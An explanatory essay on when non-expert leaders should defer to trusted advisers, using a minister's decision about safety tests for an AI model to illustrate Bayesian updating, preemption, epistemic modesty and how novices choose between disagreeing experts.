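# Deference to Trusted Experts: When Non-Specialist Leaders Should Defer, and How Deference Spreads Technical Arguments

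## What is deference to experts, and why do leaders rely on it?

Deference to experts means adopting a view because an expert holds it, without judging the reasons for it oneself. Patients defer to doctors about heart rhythms, and drivers defer to mechanics about engines. Deference has larger consequences when the person deferring runs a ministry or a company, because their decisions affect other people. A head of government may have to rule on a virus, a failing bank and a reactor design in the same month, and nobody has the training to weigh the technical arguments on all three. On most such questions the leader is a non-expert, meaning someone who cannot reliably judge the technical arguments on that question, however able they are in other areas. The leader usually does have a trusted adviser, a person or small group whose view the leader is inclined to adopt.

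During the Covid-19 pandemic, UK ministers relied on more scientific work than any of them could have redone, or even read in full. They took most of their scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work, according to Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic.

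Willard (1990) concluded in *Authority* that public decision-makers cannot avoid depending on expert testimony, and that the expert disciplines depend on authority too. Willard also saw a dilemma, in that deferring to authorities is presumptively rational but tends to end debate.

### A minister, an adviser and an AI model

Suppose a minister must decide whether to require safety tests before a company releases an AI model. The decision depends on whether the model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. The minister has read a departmental summary and some press coverage, and puts the chance at 30%. A trusted adviser, who judges such questions correctly four times in five, investigates and says that the model has the capability. The minister then requires the tests.

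A minister who defers keeps the decision but takes the belief from the adviser. That outcome could also have come about in other ways. The minister might have been persuaded, which means judging the reasons for a view and finding them good. A persuaded minister would go on believing in the danger even if the adviser turned out the next day to be a fraud. Or the prime minister might have ordered the tests, and the minister obeyed. Obedience is doing what someone in authority requires, whatever one believes, so an obedient minister can sign the order and still think the model is probably harmless. Or the minister might have delegated, which means handing the decision to someone else, and so would not need to form any view of the model.

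Persuasion is the hardest of these to tell apart from deference. According to a short note titled *Epistemic deference*, a person can defer only if they don't know the full story, because anyone who knew it would be an expert of sorts, and the adviser's authority would add nothing. The full story includes the reasoning behind rival positions as well as one's own.

By that standard, few leaders who feel persuaded have actually been persuaded. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces an exchange that shows why. Harry Collins, a sociologist who had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Collins doubted that work on a 40-metre prototype had taught the physicists enough about noise to build machines four kilometres long. Barish answered that the prototype had already reached the required noise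 level and that the extra length would provide the remaining improvement. Collins ended the transcript there and invited readers to work out his reply, which was to ask whether the prototype had used the same optical configuration planned for the big machines. It had not. Readers who could not find that reply, or one as good, understood less than the clear explanation had led them to feel. A minister leaving a clear briefing is in the same position, and can test their understanding by whether they could answer the next objection without calling the adviser.

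### Hardwig's argument

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that deference is often rational. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, have no evidence of their own. Hardwig says they can still have good reason to believe it if they have good reason to think that an expert has done the necessary inquiry, even if they could never do it themselves and would not understand its results. He thought he might lack the mathematical ability ever to possess the evidence for relativity. Calling all such beliefs irrational would have the strange consequence that people became less rational as their culture learned more, since each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

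Hardwig accepts that laypeople may raise objections to an expert's view, and that an objection will occasionally be good. But only someone with the expert's training can tell which ones are good. A layperson who overrules the expert therefore replaces a better informed judgement with a less informed one. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself."

Specialists must also defer to others, which is the part of the argument hardest to reconcile with the ideal of the independent thinker. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different regions then divided up the analysis, going through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many authors would not have known how a given number in their own paper was obtained. All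 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Each physicist was a layperson on most of what the paper covered. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or in such cases only the community as a whole can be said to know them.

He allows for exceptions. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer on finding that the expert is biased, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions ought to weigh more with a minister than with another scientist, because a scientist can test the argument whoever makes it. Where experts divide and no ranking of them settles the matter, Hardwig thinks the layperson must suspend belief or else choose on some admittedly nonrational basis. (How a non-expert might do better than that is a separate question.)

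A leader could read up on a subject instead of deferring to experts, but a person who cannot tell good sources from bad can finish an hour's reading more confident and more wrong. There is some evidence on what happens when non-experts check things for themselves, though it comes from members of the public reading news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent articles, some after being encouraged or required to search online. In the first experiment, encouragement to search made people 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one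 true switched to "false". The harm was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Ministers have civil servants to find them better sources, so the size of the effect will not carry over to them, though they may be misled in the same way.

These reasons for deferring do not justify believing whoever is nearest. *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (Simpson and Handfield, 2025) argues that the philosopher Neil Levy makes it too easy to count as rational, because if deferring to the authorities of one's own group is enough, groupthink is rational too. It gives the example of nineteenth-century explorers who relied on other people's knowledge of navigation but dismissed indigenous people's advice about food that could have saved their lives. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* (2025), Levy replies that he never defended uncritical deference,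 and that people filter what they hear by the speaker's competence and interests and by how plausible the claim is. But he also holds that non-experts who think they have caught the experts in a mistake should usually suspect that they are the ones who are wrong, and should never settle the matter without help from someone who has the relevant expertise. Both sides accept that deference has to be selective, but they disagree about how much of the selecting an untrained person can do well.

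### How far should one opinion move the minister?

The discussion so far has treated belief as all or nothing, which is too crude for decisions. The minister's 30% is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 100% for how confident the minister is that the model has the capability. If the minister's estimates are reliable, about three in ten of the claims the minister gives 30% will turn out to be true.

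Evidence changes such a number according to its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here, "correct four times in five" means that the adviser says yes to 80% of the models that have the capability and no to 80% of those that lack it. A yes is then 80% probable if the model has the capability and 20% probable if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The effect is easiest to see if we imagine 100 models like this one.

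| | Adviser says yes | Adviser says no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the capability | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Lacks it | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The adviser says yes to 38 of them, and 24 of those have the capability, so after a yes the minister should put the probability at 24/38, or about 63%. The calculation is quicker in odds. The minister starts at 30 to 70 and multiplies the first number by 4 to get 120 to 70, which is again about 63%. After a no, the probability falls to 6/62, just under 10%.

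The answer is lower than the 80% people often expect from the adviser's success rate, because the minister began by thinking the capability unlikely, and the many models without it produce a fair number of false alarms. The success rate can also mislead when an adviser gives the same answer every time. An adviser who said no about every model would be right 70 times in 100 here, but the minister would learn nothing, since the adviser would be certain to say no whether or not the model had the capability (a likelihood ratio of 1).

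This calculation assumes that an expert's say-so is evidence for the claim itself, which Hardwig denied. He would say that hearing the adviser has grounds for believing in the capability doesn't strengthen the minister's case for it, and is evidence only that the adviser knows what they are talking about. Levy treats expert testimony as strong evidence, on which people should update in the ordinary way. Levy's treatment seems better for someone who has to act, because the adviser is more likely to say yes if the capability exists. A weaker version of Hardwig's point still holds, and he thought it was enough for most of his argument. The layperson's reasons depend on the expert's, so if the adviser was guessing, the minister is relying on a guess.

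The calculation also assumes that the minister should weigh the adviser's view together with their own starting point. Some philosophers instead think the expert's judgement should replace the layperson's reasons, which they call preemption.

### Two numbers to keep apart

The minister's 30% is an independent impression, which is what a person would believe from their own reasoning, leaving out what others believe. The 63% is an all-things-considered view, which also takes account of others' beliefs. According to the reference page *Independent impression*, the distinction seems to go back to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Rolf Nelson, a reader, complained that there was no accepted term for an opinion formed before considering other people's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression".

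The minister should act on the 63%. In conversation, the 30% may be more useful, because a colleague who has already heard from the adviser could mistake the minister's 63% for a separate opinion and count the adviser twice. *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), an essay by an AI risk researcher, gives a real example. When asked in 2016 why they worked on decision theory, the author would give a long strategic argument. The more candid answer would have been that Yudkowsky was working on it, that it seemed interesting, and that the author knew mathematics. The essay recommends still deferring where necessary but saying so, so that listeners can question the source instead of an apparent consensus.

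The two numbers are harder to separate than the terms suggest. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether something a person has just looked up in an encyclopedia counts as part of their own impression or as other people's beliefs. The minister's 30% came from a summary and some newspapers, so it is independent of the adviser but not of the people who wrote those sources.

### Facts and aims

Even a perfect adviser could not tell the minister what to do, because the decision also depends on how bad the minister thinks the harm from a dangerous release would be compared with a delay. Suppose that testing would prevent the harm, and that the minister considers the harm ten times as bad as the delay. Tests are then worth requiring if the probability that the capability exists is above 10%, so the minister requires them after a yes but not after a no, which leaves the probability just below 10%.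 If the harm is twenty times as bad, the threshold drops to 5% and the minister should require tests whatever the adviser says. If it is only one and a half times as bad, the threshold is 67% and even a yes does not justify requiring them. The minister may defer on whether the capability exists, which is a question of fact, but remains responsible for judging how the harm compares with the delay and how much risk the country should run, which are questions of aims and acceptable risk.

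British ministers blurred this line in the pandemic when they spoke of "following the science", which the BBC recalled them saying constantly in the early days. The Government Office for Science (2024), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, told the inquiry that the phrase was unhelpful because it hid who was deciding. Scientists gave advice, and elected politicians had to weigh it against other considerations. The office was defending its own record, but the inquiry made a compatible finding. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* praises the quality of SAGE's advice but lists the government's failure to state clear objectives among the things that limited its effect. Advisers have to guess which facts matter if they don't know what a minister is trying to achieve.

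The line is not always clear for the adviser either. Someone has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the answer is "yes, it has the capability", and that depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Collins and Evans deal with this by separating a technical phase of a decision from a political one. They imagine that gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines. The physicists should then keep their judgment about whether they had detected strong waves but report their uncertainty differently, telling politicians that doubts too small to justify more physics research might still justify caution where lives were at stake. This gives the minister a reason to ask the adviser for a probability as well as a verdict.

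*The problem of graceful deference* argues that people rightly defer on moral questions too, and should usually follow their society's strong judgement on a matter until they have thought about it themselves. A minister may reasonably do the same when choosing aims, and may ask philosophers or the public what level of risk is tolerable. But the adviser in the example earned the minister's trust by being right about capabilities four times in five, which is not evidence that the adviser knows how much danger a country ought to accept.

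## When is it rational to adopt an adviser's view?

The calculation that took the minister from 30% to 63% treated the adviser's "yes" as one piece of evidence among others. Some philosophers think about deference this way, and their view can be called the evidential account. In practice, people usually just believe what the expert believes. The evidential account explains when that habit is right and also covers cases where it goes wrong.

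### Adopting an expert's probability

The philosopher Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, starts with a weather forecaster. When the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, Elga puts it at 60% too. Treating someone as an expert, on this definition, means adopting their probability for a claim on learning what it is:

P(H | the adviser's probability for H is x) = x

H is the claim, and the left-hand side is the listener's probability for H once they know the adviser's number. The rule makes sense only if the adviser has all the relevant information that the listener has, and reasons well from it. A forecaster who is plainly drunk doesn't reason well, and even a sober one may lack information the listener has. Elga imagines that he has secretly seeded the clouds, and that the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should then adopt the probability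 she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one follows in this way a guru.

Suppose a minister's adviser says there is an 80% chance that a model has a certain capability, having started from an even chance and looked only at the test results. The minister knows that only about three in ten models like this one have the capability, which the adviser did not take into account. Combining the adviser's odds of 80 to 20 with the background odds of 30 to 70 gives 2,400 to 1,400, or 63%. If the adviser had already allowed for the background rate, they would have said 63%, and the minister should have adopted that number. Combining it with the 30% again would count the background rate twice and give 42%. So it is worth asking an adviser what a number already includes.

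Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster is confident that it will snow tomorrow, he will believe her, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she is crazy. Nobody can be certain of having picked a good adviser, which is also a reason not to defer completely, even to an adviser who is in fact perfect.

### The minister's own reading

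Now suppose that the minister reads the company's test report and concludes that the model lacks the capability. The minister reads such reports correctly 55% of the time. A reading of "no" is therefore 45% probable if the capability exists and 55% probable if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of about 0.8. After the adviser's "yes", the odds were 120 to 70 that the capability exists. Multiplying them by 45/55 lowers the minister's probability from 63% to 58%. If the minister's reading had agreed with the adviser's, the probability would have risen to 68%.

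The minister's opinion justifies a change of about five points, perhaps less. The calculation assumes the two make unrelated mistakes and the minister noticed something the adviser hadn't already taken into account. If the adviser had seen the same reassuring paragraph and knew why it meant nothing, the minister's reading adds no information and the minister should stay at 63%.

### Experts who doubt themselves

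Elga's simple formula has a technical fault, which matters because good advisers are often unsure how good they are. Suppose an adviser reads the evidence correctly but is only 70% sure of having done so. A minister who assumes that the adviser has read the evidence correctly must be certain of it, but copying the adviser's opinions would mean being only 70% sure. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) set out this contradiction in *Deference Done Better* and show that the most popular repair is too weak.

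The repair, which resembles Elga's guru rule, tells the listener to adopt the opinion the expert would hold after learning that they were the expert. In a case from Dorst and colleagues, the listener is undecided between two possibilities, A and B, and the so-called expert always gives the true one a probability of only 20%. Telling this expert that they are the expert would reveal which possibility is true, so a listener can satisfy the repaired rule, but anyone who bet according to the expert's actual opinions would lose every time.

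Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring to use that person's probabilities rather than one's own for any decision. They compare it to giving the expert power of attorney. In their model, the payoffs still reflect the values of the person who defers, so a minister who defers uses the expert's probabilities but still judges for herself how bad the harm would be. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which holds that if the listener learns that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least some number t, the listener's own estimate should also be at least t. The preference is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

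The word "any" makes this demanding. The paper gives a case in which a listener follows the expert's lead on the probability of every claim, but should still expect to lose by letting the expert decide one bet. Deference can also be limited to one subject, as when someone trusts the forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether last weekend's bananas are still good.

The minister could likewise ask whether this adviser's probabilities should settle every decision that depends on the model's capabilities, including the drastic ones. An adviser may be able to tell a 10% risk from a 60% risk, which is all the decision about testing required, but not a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. In that case, the minister should defer on testing but not on a decision that depends on telling such small risks apart.

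### Should the adviser's view replace the minister's reasons?

Defenders of preemption think the minister should not have weighed the second reading at all, because the adviser's judgement replaces the minister's own reasons. The best-known argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about political authority. Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief in 2012.

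Raz's argument concerns track records. Suppose an adviser answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a minister answers 55 correctly, again with unrelated mistakes. They will disagree on about 47 questions, and the adviser will be right on 36 of those and the minister on 11. A minister who always follows the adviser gets 80 right. One who overrules the adviser in ten disagreements, picked more or less at random, can expect to get about 75. Giving the adviser's view extra weight helps only when it changes the minister's mind. Otherwise, the minister keeps making mistakes at the old rate.

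Zagzebski also used an experiment in which subjects guess whether a red or a green light will flash next, and green comes up 75% of the time. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about three-quarters of the time, which would make them right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses were independent of the lights. Zagzebski took this as a reason to follow an expert's advice every time.

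Under preemption, the minister can keep their own reasons in mind but doesn't weigh them when deciding what to believe. Zagzebski compares this to a driver at a red light. The driver may be in a hurry and may worry about a fine, but a driver who accepts the authority of the law doesn't weigh either when deciding whether to stop.

Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, thinks people are left defenceless if an authority's word replaces their own evidence. She imagines a churchgoer who regards a pastor as an authority on morals and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. The churchgoer has a great deal of evidence against the claim, but if the pastor's word has replaced it, believing the pastor is rational. Zagzebski had anticipated a similar objection and answered that a patient can stop regarding a doctor as an authority if the doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an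 hour for life. Lackey asks how the patient could tell that anything was wrong. The prescription seems absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills, and the doctor's word was supposed to replace that knowledge. If patients may use it to decide whether the doctor is still an authority, they are still weighing their own evidence.

Lackey also objects that cult members may conscientiously judge their leaders to be a better guide to the truth than their own thinking, because the cult supplied the standards the members use to judge. And people who ignore all other evidence while they trust an authority will have very little to guide them if they stop trusting it.

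The track-record argument doesn't require any of this. Lackey points out that a person who always follows the expert because the expert's word outweighs their other reasons would do exactly as well as a person whose other reasons had been replaced. She adds that some policies would do better, such as following the expert except when the expert's claim is highly doubtful.

That last suggestion is weaker than it looks. In the example above, the minister was right in 11 disagreements and the adviser in 36. The minister gains by overruling only if they can identify disagreements in which they are right more than half the time. Feeling certain would identify these only if the minister were more than three times as likely to feel certain when they were right as when the adviser was. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, doubts that lay certainty is that reliable,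 because a layperson's confidence that an expert is wrong often comes from not knowing the subject.

The best defence of preemption gives up some of Zagzebski's version. Thomas Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, argues that an expert's judgement screens off only the reasons that belong to the expert's field and that the expert has presumably considered. He compares these reasons to the look of an object under a red lamp. The object still looks red once you know about the lamp, but its look is no longer evidence of its colour. Similarly, a claim can still strike a layperson as absurd after the reasons for thinking so have been screened off. This is Grundmann's answer to Lackey's question about how anyone who defers could notice that a claim seems absurd.

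Grundmann thinks a layperson should reject an expert's outrageous claim only if they have a reason from outside the field. A patient may know that other doctors disagree, or that nobody could physically swallow the number of pills prescribed. A patient in pain can also reject a doctor's statement that they feel none, because they can feel it directly and the doctor cannot. Without such a reason, Grundmann thinks the layperson should accept the claim, and he gives examples in which that would be right. If a rope fits tightly around the Earth's equator and someone adds 12 metres to it, most people expect almost no gap between rope and ground, but the gap would be about 1.9 metres all the way round. Someone who rejected every expert claim that seemed obviously false would also have had to reject relativity.

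The evidential account can handle both kinds of case. Suppose the minister is 95% sure that the adviser is thinking clearly, and the adviser then says that a company built the AI model in 1850. An adviser who was thinking clearly might say this once in a million briefings, and one who was ill or joking perhaps once in a thousand. The minister should then be about 98% sure that the adviser is ill or joking. In the rope case, the minister knows that intuitions about large circles are poor and that a competent mathematician might well say something surprising, so the same reasoning favours believing the expert.

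Elga uses a restaurant bill to show when finding someone's answer absurd is a reason to reject it. Two friends work out each person's share, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. Before doing the sum, the first friend would have agreed that if the other's answer looked insane, the other had probably made a mistake, so it is reasonable for the first to favour $28. But if the second friend finds $28 equally insane, and each has been wrong about half the time when this has happened before, neither has a reason to prefer their own answer. A minister who finds a technical claim ridiculous should find out whether the adviser thinks the same of the minister's view, and which of them has usually been right.

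Grundmann argues that weighing leads to mistakes even in ordinary cases. An expert has usually considered whatever the layperson knows, so a layperson who gives that knowledge any further weight moves away from a probability that they themselves regard as better. Hexsel makes the same point against Lackey, arguing that even if an expert's word outweighs other reasons and settles what someone believes, any reason with some weight still shifts the exact probability a little. This is true of a layperson who counts the same evidence twice, but the evidential account doesn't recommend doing that. If the adviser's 63% already reflects a newspaper story, then the story has a likelihood ratio of 1 for someone who knows the 63%, and it changes nothing. When the expert has already seen all the evidence, weighing it correctly gives the same result as preemption.

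The two views seldom lead to different actions. After the contrary reading, a minister who weighs evidence is at 58%, while one who follows Zagzebski stays at 63%. They would decide differently about the tests only if they considered the harm between about 1.6 and 1.7 times as bad as the delay. The evidential account works better when an adviser says something absurd. Preemption may still be the better habit for people who know that they rationalise. Lackey quotes the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who notes that people worried about being biased have no guarantee that further deliberation will be unbiased. A minister with a political reason to want the answer "no" may do better to adopt the adviser's figure and deliberate no further.

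Even that habit needs exceptions, because experts can abuse trust. Lackey raised this in a later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). One of her examples, which Hexsel recounts, is an American gynaecologist who used his medical authority to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor says that what he is doing is standard practice, a patient whose own reasons no longer count would seem bound to believe him. Hexsel replies that preemption applies only when the layperson has good reason to think that the expert believes what he is saying, and a patient who can see what is happening has strong reason to think that he doesn't. The reply protects the theory, but it also means that the patient has to go on judging the expert. (Advisers with less sinister reasons to shade the truth raise a similar problem.)

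The debate continues, but the two camps now recommend rules that are hard to tell apart. Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, defends preemption against what he considers its ten most common challenges. Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes the evidential side and argues that people should defer to an AI system unless the question lies outside the range in which the system has been shown to work, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something relevant that the system plausibly did not consider. Grundmann's exceptions for human experts are much the same. Lange adds that AI systems are harder to question because they don't hesitate or show their reasoning. This is truer of an image classifier that reads X-rays than of a current language model, which will give reasons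 for almost anything on request.

### When being convinced is weak evidence

A minister who asks an adviser for the argument, instead of taking the adviser's word, may be no better off. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains why in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013. He read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit supposed cosmic catastrophes, and was convinced. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so convincing that he felt foolish for having believed Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him of Velikovsky's view again. He concluded that on subjects like this his sense of being convinced was no guide to the truth, and that he did better to keep the conventional view even when he couldn't answer the argument against it.

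Likelihood ratios show how much being convinced by an argument should change a leader's view. Suppose a minister finds 90% of true arguments in some field convincing, but also 80% of false ones, because the people who make them are clever and the minister doesn't know the facts they leave out. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of only 90/80, which should raise the minister's confidence that an argument is true from 30% to about 33%. A specialist who finds 90% of true arguments convincing but only 20% of false ones could go from 30% to 66% on hearing the same argument, though the two may feel equally persuaded. With these numbers, the minister would learn more from an argument that failed to convince. That happens with 10% of true arguments and 20% of false ones, so it should lower the minister's confidence from 30% to about 18%.

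This gives a leader a respectable reason to say "I can't fault your argument, and I'm not going to act on it." But a leader who says this to everyone will keep whatever beliefs they started with, and if specialists did the same, errors in their field would never be corrected. Alexander therefore limited the advice. He still trusted his own reasoning on most things, and distrusted it mainly in fields that he knew little about and that were notorious for misleading arguments.

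### How modest should a person be?

If being convinced is weak evidence for a non-expert, perhaps people should give their own opinions no special weight, which is roughly the position called epistemic modesty. Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka debated it in 2018 at a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Lewis, a former doctor, began with cases that hardly anyone disputes. If you put your bins out and see that none of your neighbours have, you have probably got the wrong day. If you disagree with a textbook, the textbook is probably right. Lewis would extend this to everything. He thinks people should move their beliefs towards an idealised consensus of the relevant experts, and count their own impression of the arguments no more than the impression of anyone equally well informed. He says this leaves him without strong views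 on most political controversies.

Elga argues that people should give the views of those they consider their equals the same weight as their own. Suppose two friends consider each other equally good judges before watching a horse race, then disagree about which horse won. If one of them feels entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree, then over a long series of races, without ever checking a result, that person would become very sure of having the better record, and so of being the better judge. This is absurd, because disagreement alone can't show who made the mistakes.

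Elga doesn't think this requires people to suspend judgement on every controversial question. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither considered the other an equally good judge of the subject to begin with. Lewis would probably see this argument as a convenient way to avoid taking opponents seriously.

Habryka accepts much of Lewis's position in principle but thinks that people who try to follow it will do badly. They first have to decide who the experts are. Most theologians believe in God, but it isn't clear that theologians are the right people to ask. Lewis himself noted that most people in the world believe in God, while people with higher IQs and philosophers lean towards atheism. But philosophers of religion, who have spent the most time on the question, lean towards belief, at least in the United States, so someone who is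 free to choose the group can choose the answer. Habryka also worries about people who go on deferring out of habit after becoming the leading expert on some narrow question, and about groups in which everyone watches everyone else (a problem that also arises when several advisers agree).

Habryka and Lewis also differ over how far general reasoning skill can substitute for knowledge of a subject. Habryka said that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, often beat the specialists. Asked whether cold fusion was possible, he said he might well trust a superforecaster who had worked on the question for a week over an average physicist. Lewis was more doubtful that the skill would carry over. He was willing to rank superforecasters above intelligence analysts if their record was better, because he thinks a good record is what makes someone an expert,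 but he pointed out that most people in the audience were not superforecasters.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more fundamental objection in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that a non-expert can sometimes see that an institution is making a mistake, and why nobody inside it is correcting it. His main example is the Bank of Japan. After reading economists who criticised the bank, he came to believe that it was creating too little money and greatly slowing the country's growth. He thought it quite possible for an outsider to know better than the central bank, because its officials had little to gain personally from getting the policy right. The bank later changed course, and he considered the results a vindication.

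The example supports less than Yudkowsky wants. He was choosing between groups of economists, which Lewis's method allows, and looking at the officials' incentives, which a modest person may also do. It is also a single case, which he chose himself. A list of every time he overruled the experts, with the results, would be much better evidence. But he has found a gap in modesty. Lewis's idealised consensus doesn't exist, so anyone working out what it would be has to use their own judgement about which experts to discount. For a minister, modesty is good advice about the model's capabilities, but it doesn't settle whose opinion of them to take.

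### Turning borrowed beliefs into decisions

A critic of modesty has argued, in an online discussion among effective altruists, that it is dangerous to act on beliefs formed by averaging your own view with the experts'. Suppose you think a new plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100, and you trust both views equally. If you average the probabilities (50%) and the payoffs ($550) separately, the plan is worth $275. If you instead average your estimate of the plan's worth ($900) with the experts' ($10), it is worth $455. If the plan costs $400, you would drop it under the first method and go ahead under the second.

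The second method is correct here. Trusting the two views equally means thinking there is an even chance that each is right. If yours is right, success is likely and valuable, and if theirs is right, it is neither. Averaging the probabilities and the payoffs separately ignores that connection. The all-things-considered chance of success is 50%, but the mistake was to multiply it by $550. If the plan succeeds, you were probably right about the payoff, so the average payoff given success is $910, and half of that is $455. The example therefore doesn't establish the critic's conclusion that people should very rarely act on their all-things-considered probabilities.

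Leaders easily make this mistake because they often get a probability from one adviser and an estimate of the stakes from another. They should ask each adviser for both, and combine the estimates only at the end. Defying experts may still be a bad bet. If you give your own view a weight of 10% instead of half, the plan in the example is worth only $99. The experts may also think that failure would do serious harm. For a pilot trying a new way of landing a plane, the harm from failure would far outweigh the benefit of success. If the experts in the example thought that failure would cost $2,000, while you thought it would cost nothing, weighting the two views equally would give the plan an expected loss of $445.

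Even a correct probability can be hard to use when it comes without reasons. *Dangers of deference* (2022), a short essay, points out that an opinion adopted from someone else lacks the detail that produced it. The person who holds it can't tell exactly how to act on it or revise it when something changes. Suppose the company tells the minister, a week after the adviser's "yes", that it has restricted the tools the model can use. The adviser would know at once whether that mattered, but the minister, who has only the "yes", can't tell whether 63% is still the right figure.

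The essay also warns that people guess an expert's beliefs from what the expert does, and so copy beliefs the expert doesn't hold. An official who hears that the adviser supports testing may infer that the adviser thinks the model is probably dangerous, when the adviser puts the chance at 15% but considers the possible harm very large. People who expect to defer also have less reason to gather information themselves. The essay recommends giving substantial weight to what one can observe directly. That advice suits a researcher, whose job is to find things out, better than a minister, who observes very little of an AI model directly. One reader of the essay answered that deferring also saves a great deal of effort, and probably makes one's beliefs more accurate if one chooses mainstream thinkers.

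A minister can recover some of the missing detail without becoming an expert by asking conditional questions, such as what the adviser would think if the company restricted the model's tools or if a second laboratory failed to reproduce the result. Elga's guru rule already required answers of this kind, since following a guru means knowing what the guru would believe given some further fact. An adviser who is only repeating a colleague's conclusion often can't provide them. Lackey describes a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer because a colleague briefly told her so, without having seen the scans herself. The specialist knows the diagnosis is correct, but she can't answer the patient's follow-up questions.

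## How can a non-expert tell whom to trust?

So far the minister has known that the adviser is right four times in five. Real ministers rarely know that about anyone, and they often have two advisers who contradict each other. Suppose a second specialist examines the same AI model and says that it couldn't break into anything. As a non-expert, the minister can't settle the disagreement by weighing the technical evidence.

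Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem. Scientists judge one another partly by checking whether a colleague's opinions agree with their own, but a novice has no opinions on the subject worth using this way. Goldman compared the novice to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks the experts' reasons may still have reasons to think that one expert's are better than the other's. He suggested looking at how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, how third parties rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

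### What an outsider can check

When two experts argue in front of a novice, only a specialist could check most of the statements that matter. Goldman calls these statements esoteric, and calls statements that anyone can check exoteric. The novice can still notice whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one answers them all and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes that as some sign that the first knows more. He puts much less weight on speed and polish, since a coached witness can have both. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this test is nearly useless when both sides have prepared. He expects skilled debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Grundmann, in a chapter titled *Experts*, agrees, and doesn't think the ability to teach a subject is a better sign, because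 people have successfully taught astrology, alchemy and phrenology.

Exoteric statements, which a non-expert can check, are more useful for exposing untrustworthy advisers than for identifying competent ones. A civil servant who knows nothing about computer security can still check whether a report contains the figure that an adviser took from it, or ask a rival expert whether the adviser has described the rival's position fairly. Grundmann lists misrepresenting opponents, picking out favourable evidence and avoiding peer review among the signs that someone doesn't deserve trust. But an adviser who does none of these things may still be incompetent.

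The minister could also ask other specialists which adviser they agree with. One adviser can't easily fake a majority, but an organised minority can look larger than it is by setting up institutes and collecting signatures. Followers who only repeat a leader's view also add no evidence for it. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he wouldn't advise a novice to side with the creationists. A dissenter who can't deny being outnumbered usually accuses the majority of groupthink, and Levy points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether the charge is fair. Good scientists routinely defer to each other, as Hardwig's physicists did, and only someone in the field can judge how much deference is healthy there.

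Degrees, posts and prizes are easier to check. Goldman treats them as judgments by existing experts that the holder has acquired the same expertise. A doctorate is hard to fake, but it isn't hard to find someone with a real one who will support an unusual position. People trying to spread doubt about climate science found an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and opponents of Covid vaccines cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. A minister who asks a third specialist to rate the two advisers must first decide whether to trust that specialist.

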